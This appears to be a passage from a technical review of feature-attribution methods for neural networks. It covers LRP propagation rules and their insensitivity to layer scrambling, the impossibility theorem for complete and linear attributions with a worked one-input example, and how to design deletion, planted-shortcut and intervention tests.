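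Sixt and colleagues proved that, given mild conditions, explanations converge under rules without negative contributions. They also tested the αβ rules, which multiply a neuron's positive contributions by α and its negative ones by β, where α − β = 1.

| LRP rule | Do maps lose information from later layers? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| z⁺-rule, also called α1β0 | Yes | Proof and experiments |
| w²-rule | Yes | Proof |
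| α2β1 | Yes | Experiments |
| α5β4 | Yes on ResNet-50, less on VGG-16 | Experiments |
| Epsilon rule in dense layers, αβ rule in convolutions | Partly on VGG-16, largely on ResNet-50 | Experiments |
| Epsilon rule with ε = 0 in every layer | No | Equal to gradient times input in these networks |

CP-LRP and AttnLRP usually use the epsilon rule for linear layers in language models, so the result from Sixt and colleagues doesn't apply to them. The softmax rule of Voita and colleagues, which ignores negative terms, is closer to the rules that failed, but Sixt and colleagues tested only image networks.

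Defenders of LRP have mainly responded by combining rules, as in the fifth row. On VGG-16, this made the maps sensitive to scrambling, but Sixt and colleagues found that the later layers could only brighten or dim whole regions, not change which details stood out.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers another reply, arguing that the maps represent the input information a network uses in its decision, rather than a score for each input. Scrambling the last layer leaves the lower layers and the features they detect intact, so a map of that information could reasonably stay similar. On this view, the maps show what the network detects, but their scores can no longer be read as shares of one particular output. Sixt and colleagues accept that such maps may suffice in some cases, for example when local features of a brain scan are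 enough to predict Alzheimer's disease.

The test can expose a bad method, but a method that passes may still be bad. For example, gradient times input responds to scrambling, but on GPT-2 small it found the subject slightly less often than random scores did. A simpler version of the test compares the maps for two different outputs, without any scrambling. When Sixt and colleagues compared maps for the correct class and a random one, the maps were almost identical for the methods that failed, with a similarity close to 1. For the other methods, the similarity ranged from 0.4 to 0.8. They suggest that the problem went unnoticed partly because the usual test images show only one object.

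### The impossibility theorem

Many users want to know from a score whether raising an input would raise the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some methods can't answer such questions reliably. The theorem has four conditions:

- The attributions are complete, so they sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
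- They are linear: if a model only adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends on its own function alone.
- At least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the same behaviour inside that range with many different behaviours outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size qualify, but linear models don't.

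Suppose a user has to decide from the relevance scores whether a model's output rises or falls with an input. Bilodeau and colleagues measure success by adding the user's lowest chance of a correct answer on any model whose output rises to the lowest chance on any model whose output falls. Random guessing gives a total of 1, and under these conditions no way of reading the scores guarantees a higher total.

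One input is enough to show why. Let f(x) = x, and let g rise with a slope of 4 up to x = 0.5 and then fall with a slope of −2:

g(x) = 4·max(0, x) − 6·max(0, x − 0.5)

Both functions equal 1 at x = 1 and 0 at the baseline of x = 0. Completeness therefore requires a score of 1 in both cases, although raising x a little increases f and decreases g. Linearity extends the problem to larger models, because adding functions of other inputs doesn't change x's score.

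| Score of x at x = 1 | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients or Shapley values, zero baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out, removed input set to zero | 1 | 1 |
| z⁺-rule | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | −2 |
| Epsilon rule, bias keeps its share | 1 | −2 |
| Epsilon rule, bias's share spread over the inputs | 1 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values are complete and linear, so the theorem covers them when its other conditions hold. Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients isn't complete on a mixture-of-experts model that selects experts anew along the path, so the theorem doesn't apply there. The scores then omit the effect of switching experts, so being outside the theorem is hardly an advantage.

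Gradient times input isn't complete, and CP-LRP and AttnLRP generally aren't either. In those two methods, biases absorb part of the relevance, and the total being distributed is the output itself rather than its difference from a baseline. In the example, the epsilon rule gets the direction right for g only because the bias keeps a relevance of 3. Spreading that 3 over the inputs makes the scores add up but removes the information about direction. Methods the theorem doesn't cover can still fail, as leave-one-out and the z⁺-rule do here.

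Despite the theorem, a score of 1 correctly gives the effect of moving x from 1 to 0. For models that simply add up functions of their inputs, complete and linear scores always give this effect. Mistakes arise when someone uses the score for a different change. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival.

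Because the theorem concerns the worst case, it doesn't show how often trained models behave like g. The paper also reports failures on average, in calculations with polynomial models and in experiments on eight tabular and image datasets. As an alternative, it proposes running the model repeatedly with changed inputs. One extra run is enough to tell f and g apart, since f(1.1) = 1.1 and g(1.1) = 0.8.

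### Choosing a test

Tests can rank attribution methods differently even on one type of model. On BERT, CP-LRP was closer to leave-one-out effects for short film reviews, while AttnLRP was better at finding the subject of a verb. The tasks differ, but both results could be correct even on the same sentences, because identifying a verb's subject is different from measuring the effect of deleting it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many attribution failures to unstated choices or to questions a method wasn't designed to answer. One should therefore decide what the map is for before comparing methods.

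The most direct way to test whether a relevance map can reveal shortcuts is to plant one. A developer can add a rare word to many positive reviews, train a model on them, and confirm that the model relies on the word by removing it. The developer then counts how often the map ranks the word near the top. Repeating the count for a second model trained without the planted word gives the rate of false alarms. A good average in a deletion test is less informative here because a method can achieve one while missing a shortcut that affects only a few texts.

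A deletion test works well when the aim is to rank evidence, for example to show a reader the five most important passages. It should use several replacements for the deleted inputs, remove inputs from most to least relevant and in reverse, and include a random order on the same model. If two methods switch rank when the replacement changes, the test hasn't shown that either is better. Choosing the propagation rules on one set of texts and testing them on another keeps a method from scoring higher just because it has more settings.

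To test whether a relevance map predicts the effects of an intervention, one has to carry out the intervention on a sample of cases and compare the sign and size of the predicted and actual changes. Correlation alone isn't enough, since scores ten times too large can correlate perfectly with the true effects. The test must also use the intervention whose effects the user wants to predict. Masking a word, replacing it with its opposite and removing the whole sentence are different interventions, and a map may predict the effects of one well and the others badly.

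For generated text, Nguyen adds that a test should change only the words that can be assigned relevance, keep everything else fixed and measure the same score that the map explains. If a map explains how a report influenced a summary, the test removes passages from the report and measures the probability that the model then assigns to the original summary. Letting the model write a new summary would test a different claim, because the new text may differ from the original after the first few words.
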